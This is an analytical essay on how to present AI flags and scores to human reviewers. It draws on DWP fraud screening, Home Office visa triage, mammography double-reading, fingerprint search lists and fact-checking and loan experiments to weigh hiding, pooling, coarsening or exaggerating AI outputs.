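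Of the women recalled after a flag from the AI alone, 22% had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a flag from one radiologist. Reviewers may have demanded stronger evidence when a flag came from the AI, but a difference like this could also arise if they applied the same standard to every flag. If most of the AI's flags pointed to skin folds and other features that a radiologist can easily dismiss, and a few pointed to likely tumours, reviewers would recall few of the women it flagged and find cancer in many of those they recalled.

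The 1,800 women in the AI-only group who were not recalled could help show which explanation is right. If 62 or more turn out to have had cancer at the time, recalling all 1,800 would have found at least as many cancers per recall as the recalls that followed one radiologist's flag did. A smaller number could still show that reviewers should have recalled some of them. Dembrower and colleagues plan to count the cancers that appear between screening rounds. Researchers could also hide from reviewers whether a flag came from an AI or a radiologist and see whether the gap in recalls disappeared.

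The German radiologists were more receptive, recalling women after 24% of displayed alerts, but that doesn't mean they trusted AI more. The Swedish AI flagged 5.5% of all scans, so each flag was probably weaker evidence than a German alert. When only the AI flagged a scan in Sweden, two radiologists had already read it as normal, whereas a German alert required only one such reading. Both differences would lead a sensible reviewer to recall fewer women in Sweden, but neither explains why a flag from one Swedish radiologist, on a scan that the other radiologist and the AI had both read as normal, carried more weight than a flag from the AI.

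## Hiding the fact that an AI sent the case

The Swedish radiologists may have dismissed some flags because they came from an AI, and other reviewers could trust a flag too much. A designer can try to prevent both mistakes by not telling reviewers which cases the AI flagged. DWP does this with its fraud model for Universal Credit advances by mixing flagged requests with random ones and not telling employees that a model sent them.

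### What the mixed queue does to suspicion

An employee who can't tell flagged requests from random ones has to give them all the same prior, the average for the queue. According to DWP's record, the model is around three times as effective as the random sample, but the record gives neither the underlying rates nor the proportions of flagged and random requests. DWP estimates that fraud and error accounted for between zero and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it advanced in 2024–25, or at most 7.5%. To illustrate with plausible numbers, suppose that 5% of random requests and 15% of flagged ones are fraudulent, and that the queue holds four flagged requests for every random one. Of every 100 requests, 12 of the 80 flagged and 1 of the 20 random are fraudulent, so the prior is 13%.

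Mixing therefore lowers suspicion of a flagged request only slightly, from 15% to 13%, but raises suspicion of a random one from 5% to 13%. Suppose the employee refuses a request when fraud is more likely than not. If she knew which requests the model had flagged, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 5.7 to refuse a flagged request and above 19 to refuse a random one. In the mixed queue, she needs a ratio above 6.7 for either, so flagged claimants are slightly better protected from refusal, but randomly selected claimants lose most of their protection.

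A larger share of control cases would protect flagged claimants better. With equal numbers of flagged and control cases, the prior would be 10% and the employee would need a ratio above 9. But the department would then review many more honest people, and review delays their payments. Flagged requests that employees approve take a median of one day longer to pay than requests approved automatically.

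Those automatic approvals also limit what the department can hide. An employee who receives a request can infer that something selected it for review, even if she doesn't know what. The department has also published that it uses a model and mixes in control cases, so the only secret is which requests the model flagged. To make requests in the queue as likely to be innocent as requests in general, the department would have to fill it almost entirely with random cases, and the model would then save very little work.

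### The case for hiding the flag

Hiding the flag makes an employee less likely to count the same evidence twice. The model scores a request using details that the employee also reviews. Suppose odd bank details raised a request's score. An employee who knew about the flag and then noticed the bank details would probably count them twice. If she doesn't know about the flag, she can count them once, provided she starts from the rate of fraud among all requests. If she starts instead from the 13% rate she has learned from experience with her own queue, some of the double counting returns, because details like these helped put requests in that queue.

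Hiding also makes the threefold figure more credible. If employees knew which requests the model had picked, and suspicion led them to refuse 15% of those but only 5% of the control cases, the model would appear three times as effective as a lottery even if it were no better.

Their decisions may also affect the next version of the model, because the department retrains it on the outcomes of past advances. If suspicion of flagged requests had led them to refuse too many, the new version would learn that the old flags were correct and flag more requests of the same kind.

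The department has already used these decisions to find a weakness in the model. According to DWP, the model was more likely to flag requests from non-UK nationals than from UK nationals, but employees refused the flagged requests of both groups at equivalent rates. The model also flagged some older age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, yet employees refused a smaller share of the flagged requests from those older groups. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for these groups and decided to retrain it. If employees had known about the flags, they might have become suspicious and refused more requests from the same groups, hiding the mismatch between flags and refusals.

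None of this protects against mistakes that employees would make anyway. If they have wrongly refused a certain kind of claim for years, a model trained on those refusals will learn to flag it. Employees will then refuse these claims again without knowing that the model flagged them, so they will refuse flagged claims more often than randomly sampled ones.

The IMA, a watchdog for EU citizens' rights, closed its inquiry into the model in August, satisfied that the department had effective safeguards against bias (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). It relied partly on classified information, so outsiders can't tell how much the blinding influenced its conclusion.

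### What employees lose

The drawback is that employees decide without useful evidence. At the rates in the example, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. A screening programme can hide an AI's score from a radiologist and let a conference combine it with the radiologist's opinion afterwards. At DWP the employee's decision is final, so nobody considers the score again once it has helped to fill her queue.

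The financial loss is probably small. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that employees rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. If showing the flags helped them stop a tenth more fraud by value, the extra saving would be under £170,000 a year. Showing the flags would also lead employees to refuse advances to more of the honest claimants whom the model had flagged, and to fewer of those picked by lottery.

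Employees might gain more from knowing the reason for a flag, because they could check that detail first. A note such as "verify the bank account" would reveal that the case was flagged, but the department could attach similar notes to control cases.

### Visa applications in red, amber and green

The Home Office took the opposite approach with visas. Its "streaming tool", introduced in 2015, used a series of yes-or-no questions to rate each application green, amber or red for the officer who would decide it. Red meant that the applicant's circumstances made refusal more likely, so the colour suggested a decision as well as a risk.

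Bolt (2017), then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, warned in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* that the tool could become a "de facto decision-making tool". Bolt worried that confirmation bias might lead officers to overlook evidence that contradicted the colour and rely on evidence that supported it. The table shows what happened to visit visa applications at the Croydon office in January and February 2017, and how many decisions the office expected from an officer each day.

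| Rating | Applications | Refused | Expected decisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 |

The refusal rates do not prove that the colours influenced officers. A tool that sorted applications well would produce the same pattern even if officers never looked at its ratings, and officers approved nearly half of the red applications. Because every application carried its colour, the Home Office could not separate the tool's accuracy from its influence, which DWP can at least try to do.

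The working arrangements made it easier to follow the colour rating. At 75 decisions a day, an officer had about six minutes for each green application. Managers concentrated their checks on decisions that went against the rating, such as a refused green or an approved red, so officers were more likely to be reviewed when they disagreed with the tool. Even so, officers went against the rating more than 3,600 times in the two months, and Croydon had five managers to check those decisions. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them.

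In early 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, brought a legal challenge against the tool, according to *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023). They argued that the tool, which used nationality, discriminated by race and contained feedback loops. In such a loop, officers refuse more people of one nationality because the tool rates them red, those refusals enter the risk data, and the tool then rates even more of them red. The Home Office withdrew the tool that August as part of its response.

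### The "complex" label

The replacement sorts applications by complexity instead of risk. In its first version, staff checked each application against four criteria: residence in or recent travel to Britain, Ireland or much of Europe, a trip costing no more than a tenth of the applicant's annual income, two years of steady employment for the applicant or a sponsor, and a planned stay of less than a month. Applications that met at least three were classed as "non-complex" and went to a junior officer, while the rest were classed as "complex" and went to a more senior one.

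These criteria look like signs that a visitor will go home, which the old tool was built to predict. None of them measures how hard an application is to decide. Someone who has never travelled to Europe and wants to stay for two months may have clear paperwork, but the application still counts as complex.

The link with risk became explicit in late 2021, when the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination and partly automated the routing. At the end of 2022, 41 of the system's 42 "risk profiles" sent matching applications to the complex queue. One profile covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a certain place. The justification was that about 6% of the people it matched had claimed asylum after getting a visa. Neal's inspectors couldn't see how the profile would address that risk, since it didn't require any particular check.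 The Home Office replied that sending the application to a senior officer was itself extra scrutiny.

Officers could still see how the system had routed an application, because staff copied its notes into the case file. Senior officers told the inspectors that they did not look at the result, and one junior officer said, "We look at the case and don't trust the CARS", using the system's acronym. But even without looking, a senior officer can tell that either the system or a junior colleague classified an application as complex, because non-complex applications go to junior officers.

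She can't infer from the case's arrival why the AI sent it. The applicant's trip may be unusually expensive, or the applicant may match a profile based on asylum claims, and these call for different priors. The label alone gives her a vague reason for suspicion and nothing specific to check.

Some staff did treat the routing as a sign of risk. Junior officers said they used their knowledge of the risk profiles to decide which applications to pass up as complex. At one office, allocators ignored the non-complex label on applications from certain visa centres because officers so often reclassified them. A manager said that for one nationality with its own risk profiles, officers could refuse an application without extra checks but had to send it for checks before approving it. The profiles could therefore make refusal more likely even if they didn't change what officers believed, because refusing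 took less work.

Neal judged that the Home Office had "designed out" the old tool's ethical problems. In a sample of 100 files, inspectors were completely satisfied in 81 that the routing had not influenced the decision. In the other 19, officers had written that they had taken the routing into account. Staff said this was standard wording, and the Home Office said it needed a record that an officer of the right grade had decided the case. The 81 files are weak evidence of independence, though, because an officer unconsciously influenced by the label would not mention it in her notes. One manager, comparing the routing with the old colours, said it "doesn't influence the decision as much as it used to", which suggests that it still had some influence.

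The managers also had an argument against hiding the routing, which was that an officer who is unaware of known risks may decide badly. The inspection offers some support for using this information in targeted checks. In one week at Croydon, staff found 80 to 100 forgeries among applications that the system had sent for checks, notably more than before the system was introduced. A specialist team that knows which document to verify can use a warning better than an officer who knows only that a case is complex. Home Office (2023) accepted all of Neal's recommendations, including one to end unauthorised local routing practices, and made the system permanent.

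### Concealing who read the mammogram first

To test whether a label sways people, researchers have to show them similar cases with and without it. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists read every woman's scans after a first reader, either an AI or one of five other radiologists, had drawn boxes around suspicious areas. The boxes looked the same either way, and the researchers randomly chose the type of first reader and, separately, whether to reveal it.

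When the radiologists knew who had read the scans first, they corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. (These seem to be shares of all readings, including those with no error to correct. The paper's counts for individual breasts imply that the radiologists corrected nearly half of the first readers' errors.) Their final decisions were also more accurate when they knew, with the odds of being correct about 1.4 times as high. This suggests that they were not just overruling the first reader more often regardless of whether it was right.

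Concealment therefore seems to have made decisions worse. But both percentages combine scans read first by the AI with scans read first by a person, so they don't show whether knowing that the first reader was an AI helped the radiologists any more than knowing it was a colleague.

Another comparison looked directly at whether the AI or a person read first. For first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first, mainly because the radiologists were better at overturning its false alarms. They may have been more sceptical of the AI, but the estimate also includes the half of readings in which they didn't know who had gone first. Some of the AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. For example, it drew boxes around normal tissue, and the radiologists rejected 63% of its false alarms over large calcium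 deposits but only 21% of those over benign masses. Their corrections did not make up for the AI's extra false alarms, and final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a person did.

The radiologists also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that another radiologist had marked. If distrust were the reason, most of these dismissals would probably have come when the radiologists knew about the AI. They were split almost evenly, with seven when the radiologists knew and six when the AI's role was hidden. This gives some support to the idea that Swedish reviewers dismissed AI flags because the signs were subtle, although 13 cases are too few to be sure.

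The study tested the effect of hiding where an opinion came from, but DWP hides more than that. The radiologists could always see the first reader's boxes. They also read every woman's scans, so they could infer nothing from being sent a particular one.

### Shuffling a ranked list

A reviewer can also pick up a computer's assessment from the order of the cases. When police search a database for a fingerprint from a crime scene, the computer returns a list of candidates with the most similar first, and an examiner compares them with the print. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 of these lists as part of their normal casework and varied the position of the matching print. Each list had 15 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons.

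The match's position in the computer's list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive. When they identified the wrong person, that person's print was more likely to be near the top of the list, even when the correct match was further down. Dror and Wertheim (2011) report in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* that the computer's similarity scores for the matching prints had no effect on examiners, so hiding only the scores would probably not have helped.

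Examiners have a good reason to favour the top of the list, where most matches appear. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, point out that if 95% of matches come first, examiners may pay less attention to the other candidates or skip them. The Dutch police are considering whether to remove the score and shuffle the list, but Gibb and Riemen say the idea needs more research. Shuffling would remove any reason to favour one candidate over another, but it would also slow the examiner down. In a shuffled list of 15, she would reach the match at the eighth candidate on average, instead of usually finding it at the first.

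Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, suggest the same remedy for face searches. They showed 149 laypeople a picture of a robber and three possible matches with randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the face with the highest score as the most similar to the robber, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest. But they were about equally likely to pick each of the three as the robber. The face with the highest score always came first, so its position could explain some or all of the difference in ratings.

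Some researchers object that extra information can make an examiner's decisions more accurate. Stewart and Kukucka reply that a court expects an examiner's opinion to come from her expertise in comparing faces or prints. If the opinion also reflects other evidence in the case, the court may count that evidence twice. This reply is strongest where someone else will combine the evidence later, as a court does, so it has less force at DWP, where no one has that role.

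Even with a careful blinding procedure, examiners can sometimes infer what was hidden from them. When a Dutch examiner finds a match, two others compare the prints without seeing any earlier conclusions. But they receive only pairs that a colleague has matched, so anyone who knows the procedure can work out what the colleague concluded. The police could prevent this by mixing in pairs that do not match, much as DWP mixes in random requests. For face searches, Stewart and Kukucka similarly suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as someone who had already died. An examiner who picks one of them has certainly made a mistake, so the police could use these faces to estimate error rates. DWP can't do the same with its control cases, because it doesn't know for certain which of those claimants are honest.

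## Showing or withholding the AI's score on deferred cases

A designer who tells reviewers that the AI deferred a case can still withhold the AI's score. A reviewer who sees the score may search less carefully or copy the AI's mistakes, but without it she may lack useful evidence. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the whole system did barely better when people saw the AI's score for each statement it was unsure about than when they saw only the average score of all such statements.

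### What V(x) measures

The economists designed their experiment to measure V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated score of x. If people who see a score of 0.5 are right 62% of the time, V(0.5) is 0.62. V(x) reflects how hard people search, how much they trust the AI and how well they weigh its score against what they find, so a designer doesn't have to measure these separately.

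V helps with two decisions. The first is which cases to automate. If an AI gives a statement a calibrated score of 0.8 and answers "true", it will be right 80% of the time. In general, its accuracy at a score of x is the larger of x and 1 − x. If V(0.8) is only 0.78, the AI should decide those cases itself. A perfectly rational reviewer would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy its answer, but real reviewers sometimes overrule it when they shouldn't.

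The second decision is whether to show people the score of each case or to pool several cases and show only their average. Suppose people are right 70% of the time when they see a score of 0.3 or 0.7, but 62% of the time when they see 0.5. If two statements have scores of 0.3 and 0.7, people will get 70% of such statements right when they see each score and 62% right when they see the average for both. Showing the scores is better here because V is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its curve lies above the curve.

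If V(0.5) were 0.75 instead, perhaps because people search harder when a score is uncertain, the curve would bulge upwards and pooling would be better. If V were a straight line between 0.3 and 0.7, the choice would make no difference.

V is convex for a rational reviewer who always searches equally hard and whose evidence is independent of the AI's, because she can ignore any detail that doesn't help. If her effort depends on what she is shown, V may not be convex. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40% and led to lower overall accuracy. A designer therefore has to measure V before deciding what to show.

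### Five designs

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 American adults each checked 30 statements based on Wikipedia. With each statement they saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities by grouping statements by GPT-4o's raw score and replacing that score with the share of true statements in the group. Participants then entered their own probability, and anything above 50% counted as an answer of "true". They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and learned after each statement whether it was true.

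People got 73.5% of cases right, almost the same as the 73.3% GPT-4o would have got alone. But they did worse than the AI when its score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and better in between. At a score of 0.5, where the AI alone would do no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. V looked roughly convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity. According to these estimates, the best design was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and have people decide the rest with its scores shown.

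The second stage tested that design and four others. In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each checked 40 statements, eight under each design, in random order. The table gives the accuracy the researchers predicted from the first stage and the accuracy they observed. Both figures cover all statements, including any the AI settled.

| Statements people decided | What people saw | Predicted | Observed |
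|---|---|---|---|
| All | The score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| All | The share of all statements that were true (65%) | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| All | One of three average scores (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Scores of 0.33–0.69 | The score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Scores of 0.40–0.67 | The average score (0.57) | 74.8% | 74.7% |

Before the first stage began, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*) committed to testing V's predictions in this way. They added the design with three averages in an amendment because it would be a better test.

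When people decided every statement, seeing the scores raised their accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, accuracy was 0.2 points higher with scores than with the average alone, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

The 0.2-point gain understates the effect on deferred statements, because people decided only about 45% of statements in the design with scores. On those alone, the gain would be about half a point, and the margin of error would allow for roughly one and a half points. This conversion is rough because the two designs deferred slightly different statements.

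The ranges differ because hiding the scores makes it worthwhile to automate more. For example, if the AI answers "false" to a statement with a score of 0.35, it has a 65% chance of being right. People who see the score do slightly better, so the AI should defer to them. But people who see only the average of 0.57 have a predicted accuracy of 64%, so if the designer hides the scores, the AI should settle the statement itself.

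### Why the score added so little

People did about equally well across the whole range of deferred statements, where the AI was unsure. They were right about 67% of the time when the AI's score was 0.33, 62% at 0.5 and 69% at 0.69.

These figures limit how much showing the scores could improve accuracy. Suppose a third of the deferred statements scored 0.33 and the rest 0.69, the two ends of the range, for an average of 0.57. People would get about 68% right if they saw the scores and 64% if they saw only the average. Real scores are spread across the range, and this four-point gap shrinks as more of them fall near the middle.

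Scores close to 0 or 1 help people most. A system that defers only when it is uncertain decides those cases itself, so its reviewers never see those scores.

V was also close to a straight line within the low and high ranges. This is why people did as well with three averages as with exact scores when they decided every statement. Knowing whether the AI rated a statement as probably false, uncertain or probably true helped them, but more detail had no measurable benefit. Similarly, when cases are escalated, a reviewer who knows the average score in a high-risk queue might gain little from the score of each case, although V could have a different shape for other tasks and reviewers.

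### What the referral is worth

People in the last design in the table did not see individual scores, but the screen showed them that 57% of referred statements were true, so they knew what a referral implied. A designer who tells people nothing about the deferred cases withholds that percentage as well as the scores.

That could lose about four percentage points of accuracy in the system where the AI accepts every statement scored above 0.58 as true and people decide the rest without scores. Agarwal and colleagues predict 65.3% accuracy on the rest if people adjust their beliefs to the statements they receive, and 61.2% under the fixed-reviewer assumption. The higher figure is calculated from V, and nobody in the experiment worked under that rule.

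The shape of V explains the four points. An accuracy of 65.3% is consistent with an average score below one-half, so most of the remaining statements must be false. Someone who starts from the overall share of 65% therefore wrongly leans towards "true".

The design with three averages gives some experimental evidence that people do adjust. When people knew only the overall share, they got 61% of the statements in the low range right. When the screen showed them the average for that range, 0.24, they got 73% right. In the high range, accuracy rose from 74% to 78%. Under the fixed-reviewer assumption, accuracy would not have improved in either range.

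But these participants saw the average on the screen. A reviewer who sees only "the model defers to you" has to estimate it, and the hospital clinicians who missed more diagnoses after that message may have estimated it wrongly. A designer who hides the scores can avoid this problem by stating what share of deferred cases are positive.

### Scores and effort

One argument for hiding scores is that people stop searching once the AI seems sure. In the first stage of the experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the score was 1 than when it was 0.5, and they opened the search link and used outside sources less often.

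Some of that difference could arise because statements that are easy for the AI are also easy for people. The second stage allows a fairer comparison, between people who decided every statement with scores and without them. Scores shortened the average time from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and reduced the use of outside sources from 69.4% of statements to 63.0%. The time saved depended on the score:

| AI's score | Change in time when people saw it |
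|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | −4.4 seconds |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | −1.0 second |
| Above 0.75 | −7.0 seconds |

The one-second drop in the middle range could be due to chance, so concern about effort is little reason to hide the score for most deferred statements.

These times also show no sign that an uncertain score made people try harder. If they had taken a score near 0.5 as a warning that the statement was difficult, they should have spent longer on it than people who saw no score. They took about the same time and used outside sources slightly less often. This is some evidence against the idea that people concentrate when they learn an AI is unsure, although a probability may not work as a warning the way the words "AI model deferred" might.

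Searching less only slightly weakened people's own evidence. The economists used people's answers and measures of effort to estimate how often that evidence would point to the right answer. Showing the scores lowered this rate by 2.7 points when the score was below 0.25, and changed it by 0.3 points or less elsewhere.

### Too much confidence in their own evidence

People who saw a confident score could have matched the AI by copying it. They did worse, possibly because they gave the AI's score too little weight or their own evidence too much.

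The participants were overconfident. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true.

To separate the two explanations, Agarwal and colleagues used the statements people had checked without scores to estimate how good their own evidence was. They then compared how people combined that evidence with the AI's score and how an ideal reasoner would have done so. Correcting the weight people gave their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines their evidence with the score in the same way.

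They also fitted a simpler model that gives one weight to the AI's score and another to the person's own evidence. If the two are independent, both weights should be 1. These participants gave the AI's score a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6. Radiologists in the chest X-ray study gave them weights of 0.26 and 0.87.

Different weights can lead to the same mistake. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI's score is 0.8, and a reviewer finds evidence that is 2.5 times as probable if the statement is false. The score gives odds of 4 to 1 that the statement is true, and her evidence should lower them to 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%. In the model, each weight is a power to which the reviewer raises either the AI's odds or the 2.5 ratio for her own evidence. With the lay participants' weights, which overrate the reviewer's own search, she would treat the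 AI's odds as about 3 to 1 and her own ratio as about 4.3, and arrive at 41%. With the radiologists' weights, which underrate the AI, she would arrive at about 39%. In both cases she would wrongly overrule the AI.

The economists suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overestimate their own abilities. If so, designers should be cautious about applying results from one group to the other. Teaching the radiologists how accurate the AI is might help them, but it would do little for the fact-checkers, who need to learn how often their own searches mislead them.

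Experts' overconfidence in their own evidence does less harm on deferred cases. When the AI's score is close to 0.5, even an ideal reasoner would rely almost entirely on her own evidence, so an expert who gives hers too much weight ends up with too extreme a probability but rarely a different answer. Overconfidence is harmful mainly when the AI's score is close to 0 or 1 and people overrule it, but with automation the AI decides those cases itself.

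A further calculation supports this. The economists built a classifier that combined people's own probabilities with the AI's scores as well as their data allowed, and it reached 75.3%. The design in which the AI settled the confident statements and people decided the rest reached 74.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable. So collecting people's opinions and merging them with the AI's scores would have improved little on that design.

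### Exaggerated scores

If people give an AI's score too little weight relative to their own evidence, a designer might want to exaggerate it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested exaggerated scores in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), using four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online posts, and a person's income level from census details.

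Participants answered each question, saw the advice marked on a scale and could then change their answer. The researchers called the advice AI, but it was the average answer of earlier participants. From the first round of data, they built a model of when people change their minds and used it to find how much exaggerating the advice's confidence should help most. The chosen exaggeration made even barely confident advice look fairly confident.

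For each task, 50 Americans were randomly given either the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. When two of the tasks were repeated with British participants, accuracy was 5.2 points higher with exaggerated advice.

But the participants never learned whether the advice on any question had been right, so they had little chance of noticing the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how people adapt over time, and they write that their methods are not suitable for practical use. The advice in their study was also usually better than people's first answers. On deferred statements in the fact-checking task, the AI would be right at most 69% of the time and sometimes only half the time, so pushing people to follow it would help much less.

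Agarwal and colleagues imagined a designer who assumes that people will always take the displayed score at face value. To maximize their accuracy, the designer would show 1 for every actual score of 0.75 or more and 0 for every actual score of 0.32 or less. The designer would expect people deciding every statement to get 74.7% right, compared with 73.5% when they see the actual scores. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that if people learned what the displayed scores meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly worse than with the actual scores.

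The gain disappears because people can then infer from a displayed "100%" only that the true score was between 0.75 and 1. Exaggeration therefore pools these scores, which lowers accuracy when V is convex. The exaggeration was meant to stop people from overruling the AI when it is confident, and automation does this without deceiving anyone.

This was also a calculation, and it assumes that people learn. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) show that people can learn quickly. They asked 200 people to judge whether an AI's answers were right, with its stated confidence as the only useful clue. Among those who saw an overconfident AI, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten of 50 rounds to 87% in the last ten.

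These participants found out after every answer whether they were right. Many reviewers wait months for that information or never get it, so they might believe exaggerated scores for much longer. When they discover the exaggeration, the designer may lose more than was gained from it. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) suggests this, because participants who were helped to recognise that an AI's confidence was miscalibrated trusted both its scores and its predictions less.

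### Does only the average matter?

All the predictions from V require people's accuracy to depend only on the average score of the cases behind the message they see. People who see 0.7 should be equally accurate whether every case behind it scored 0.7 or half scored 0.5 and half 0.9. This would hold for a rational reviewer with evidence independent of the AI's. It would also hold for a reviewer who gives her own evidence too much weight or searches less when the AI is confident, as long as her behaviour depends only on the number she sees.

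The assumption gave accurate predictions in the second stage. Every prediction in the table was within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy. The largest error came when people decided every statement and knew only the overall share of true ones. They got 68.9% right, compared with a predicted 67.3%, a statistically significant difference.

The likely reason is that statements on which the AI is confident are also a little easier for people. A statement that scores 0.65 is fairly difficult, but a pool that averages 0.65 includes many statements that score close to 0 or 1, and people can classify some of these easily without knowing the score. Accuracy on the pool is therefore higher than V(0.65).

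When people saw scores on every statement, their accuracy was also 1.2 points lower in the second stage than in the first. This doesn't count against the assumption, because both groups saw the exact score. The second group checked more statements and worked faster, which may explain the drop. Together, the two errors mean that when people decided everything, showing scores raised accuracy by 3.5 points instead of the predicted 6.2.

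The assumption would fail more badly if reviewers saw the same evidence as the AI. The economists calculate that people deciding every statement without scores would have got 73.5% right if their own readings had always matched the AI's scores, 4.6 points more than they actually did. Radiologists who read the same image as the AI are closer to this situation than fact-checkers with a search engine, so V would probably overstate how much radiologists lose when a designer hides the score.

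### When showing the AI's output does harm

Showing an AI's output can still lower people's accuracy, as the AI's predictions did on the camera-trap pictures. One important difference is that those people saw a label, while the fact-checkers saw a calibrated probability. A score of 0.55 shows that the AI is close to guessing, but the label "AI model predicts no animal present" is the same whether the AI is 55% or 95% sure.

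Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, trained a system to decide case by case whether to show people an AI's output. They used earlier experiments in which some people had worked with the AI and others without it. When people had to spot fraudulent emails, always showing the output reduced their accuracy from about 79% to 76%. When they had to classify noisy images and the output was a short list of likely categories, always showing it raised their accuracy from about 77% to 85%.

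Giacchetta and colleagues' system estimates how often people would be wrong with and without the AI's output, and shows it where the difference is greatest. On the emails, accuracy peaked at about 81%, when people could see the output in at most 30% of cases. A simpler rule, which showed the output when the AI was most uncertain, never did better than showing nothing. The researchers explain that uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not how much the output would help. A designer who withholds predictions on all deferred cases also relies on uncertainty, and might hide some predictions that would have helped.

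They then ran two studies with 545 people in total, comparing their system, which chose when to show the output, with a design in which people asked for it when they wanted it. On the images, people were right 80% of the time when the system chose and 77% when they chose for themselves. On the emails, people did about equally well with both designs.

People followed the advice on emails 85% of the time when it appeared unasked and 96% when they had requested it. Those who asked may have had weaker opinions of their own, so this doesn't prove that asking makes people more receptive. But designers could hide the score on a deferred case until the reviewer asks for it, an option the fact-checking experiment did not test.

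### The estimate for a newer model

GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024, but much stronger ones have since replaced it. V describes people rather than the AI, so Agarwal and colleagues could estimate how the best design would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, without recruiting new participants. They scored 5,000 of the statements with the new model and applied the V from their first stage.

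| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with scores | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI defers uncertain statements, with scores | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements deferred | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, the newer model, deferral is only about 0.4 points more accurate than full automation. Sol's scores are rarely close to 0.5, and most of the statements it would defer have scores near the ends of the range, where people are hardly better than the AI. On the deferred statements alone, people's advantage over the AI would be about three points with Sol, compared with about five with GPT-4o. If people had the final say on every statement, they would overrule Sol often enough to lower accuracy by more than three points.

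The newer model's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%. The economists checked 20 of its apparent errors by hand and found that the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

The estimate also assumes that people would do as well on statements Sol gives a certain score as they did on statements GPT-4o gave the same score. GPT-4o had no internet access, so a person could often use a quick search to settle a statement it had scored as uncertain. Sol searches the web before it defers. If people search the same pages and find the same gaps, they may do no better than Sol on the statements it defers to them.

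## Showing part of the score, or showing it after a first judgment

When a reviewer has no information the AI lacks, an exact score may help her less than being told only whether the score is above or below 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found this with professional loan specialists. A designer can also show how sure the AI is without showing its answer, send reasons with the case, or hold back the AI's output until the reviewer has made a first judgment. These designs differ in how much they reveal about why the case reached her.

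### A score with two levels

Dreyfuss and Hoong asked 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or deny real applications to the lender Home Credit. About 66% of the applicants later repaid on time. Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five designs, in random order, and earned 10 cents for every correct one. The AI's score was its estimate of the chance of repayment.

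| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The exact score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The cut at 50 gave the best results, and specialists decided about three seconds faster with it than with the exact score. The exact score was not significantly better than no AI. Adjusting for how easy each application was narrows the gap between the cut at 50 and the exact score from four points to about three.

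The specialists gave too little weight to the AI's score and too much to their own reading of the file. The AI had used everything they could see, and their reading added nothing to its score. The best policy was therefore to approve every applicant who scored above 50, which would have been right 82% of the time.

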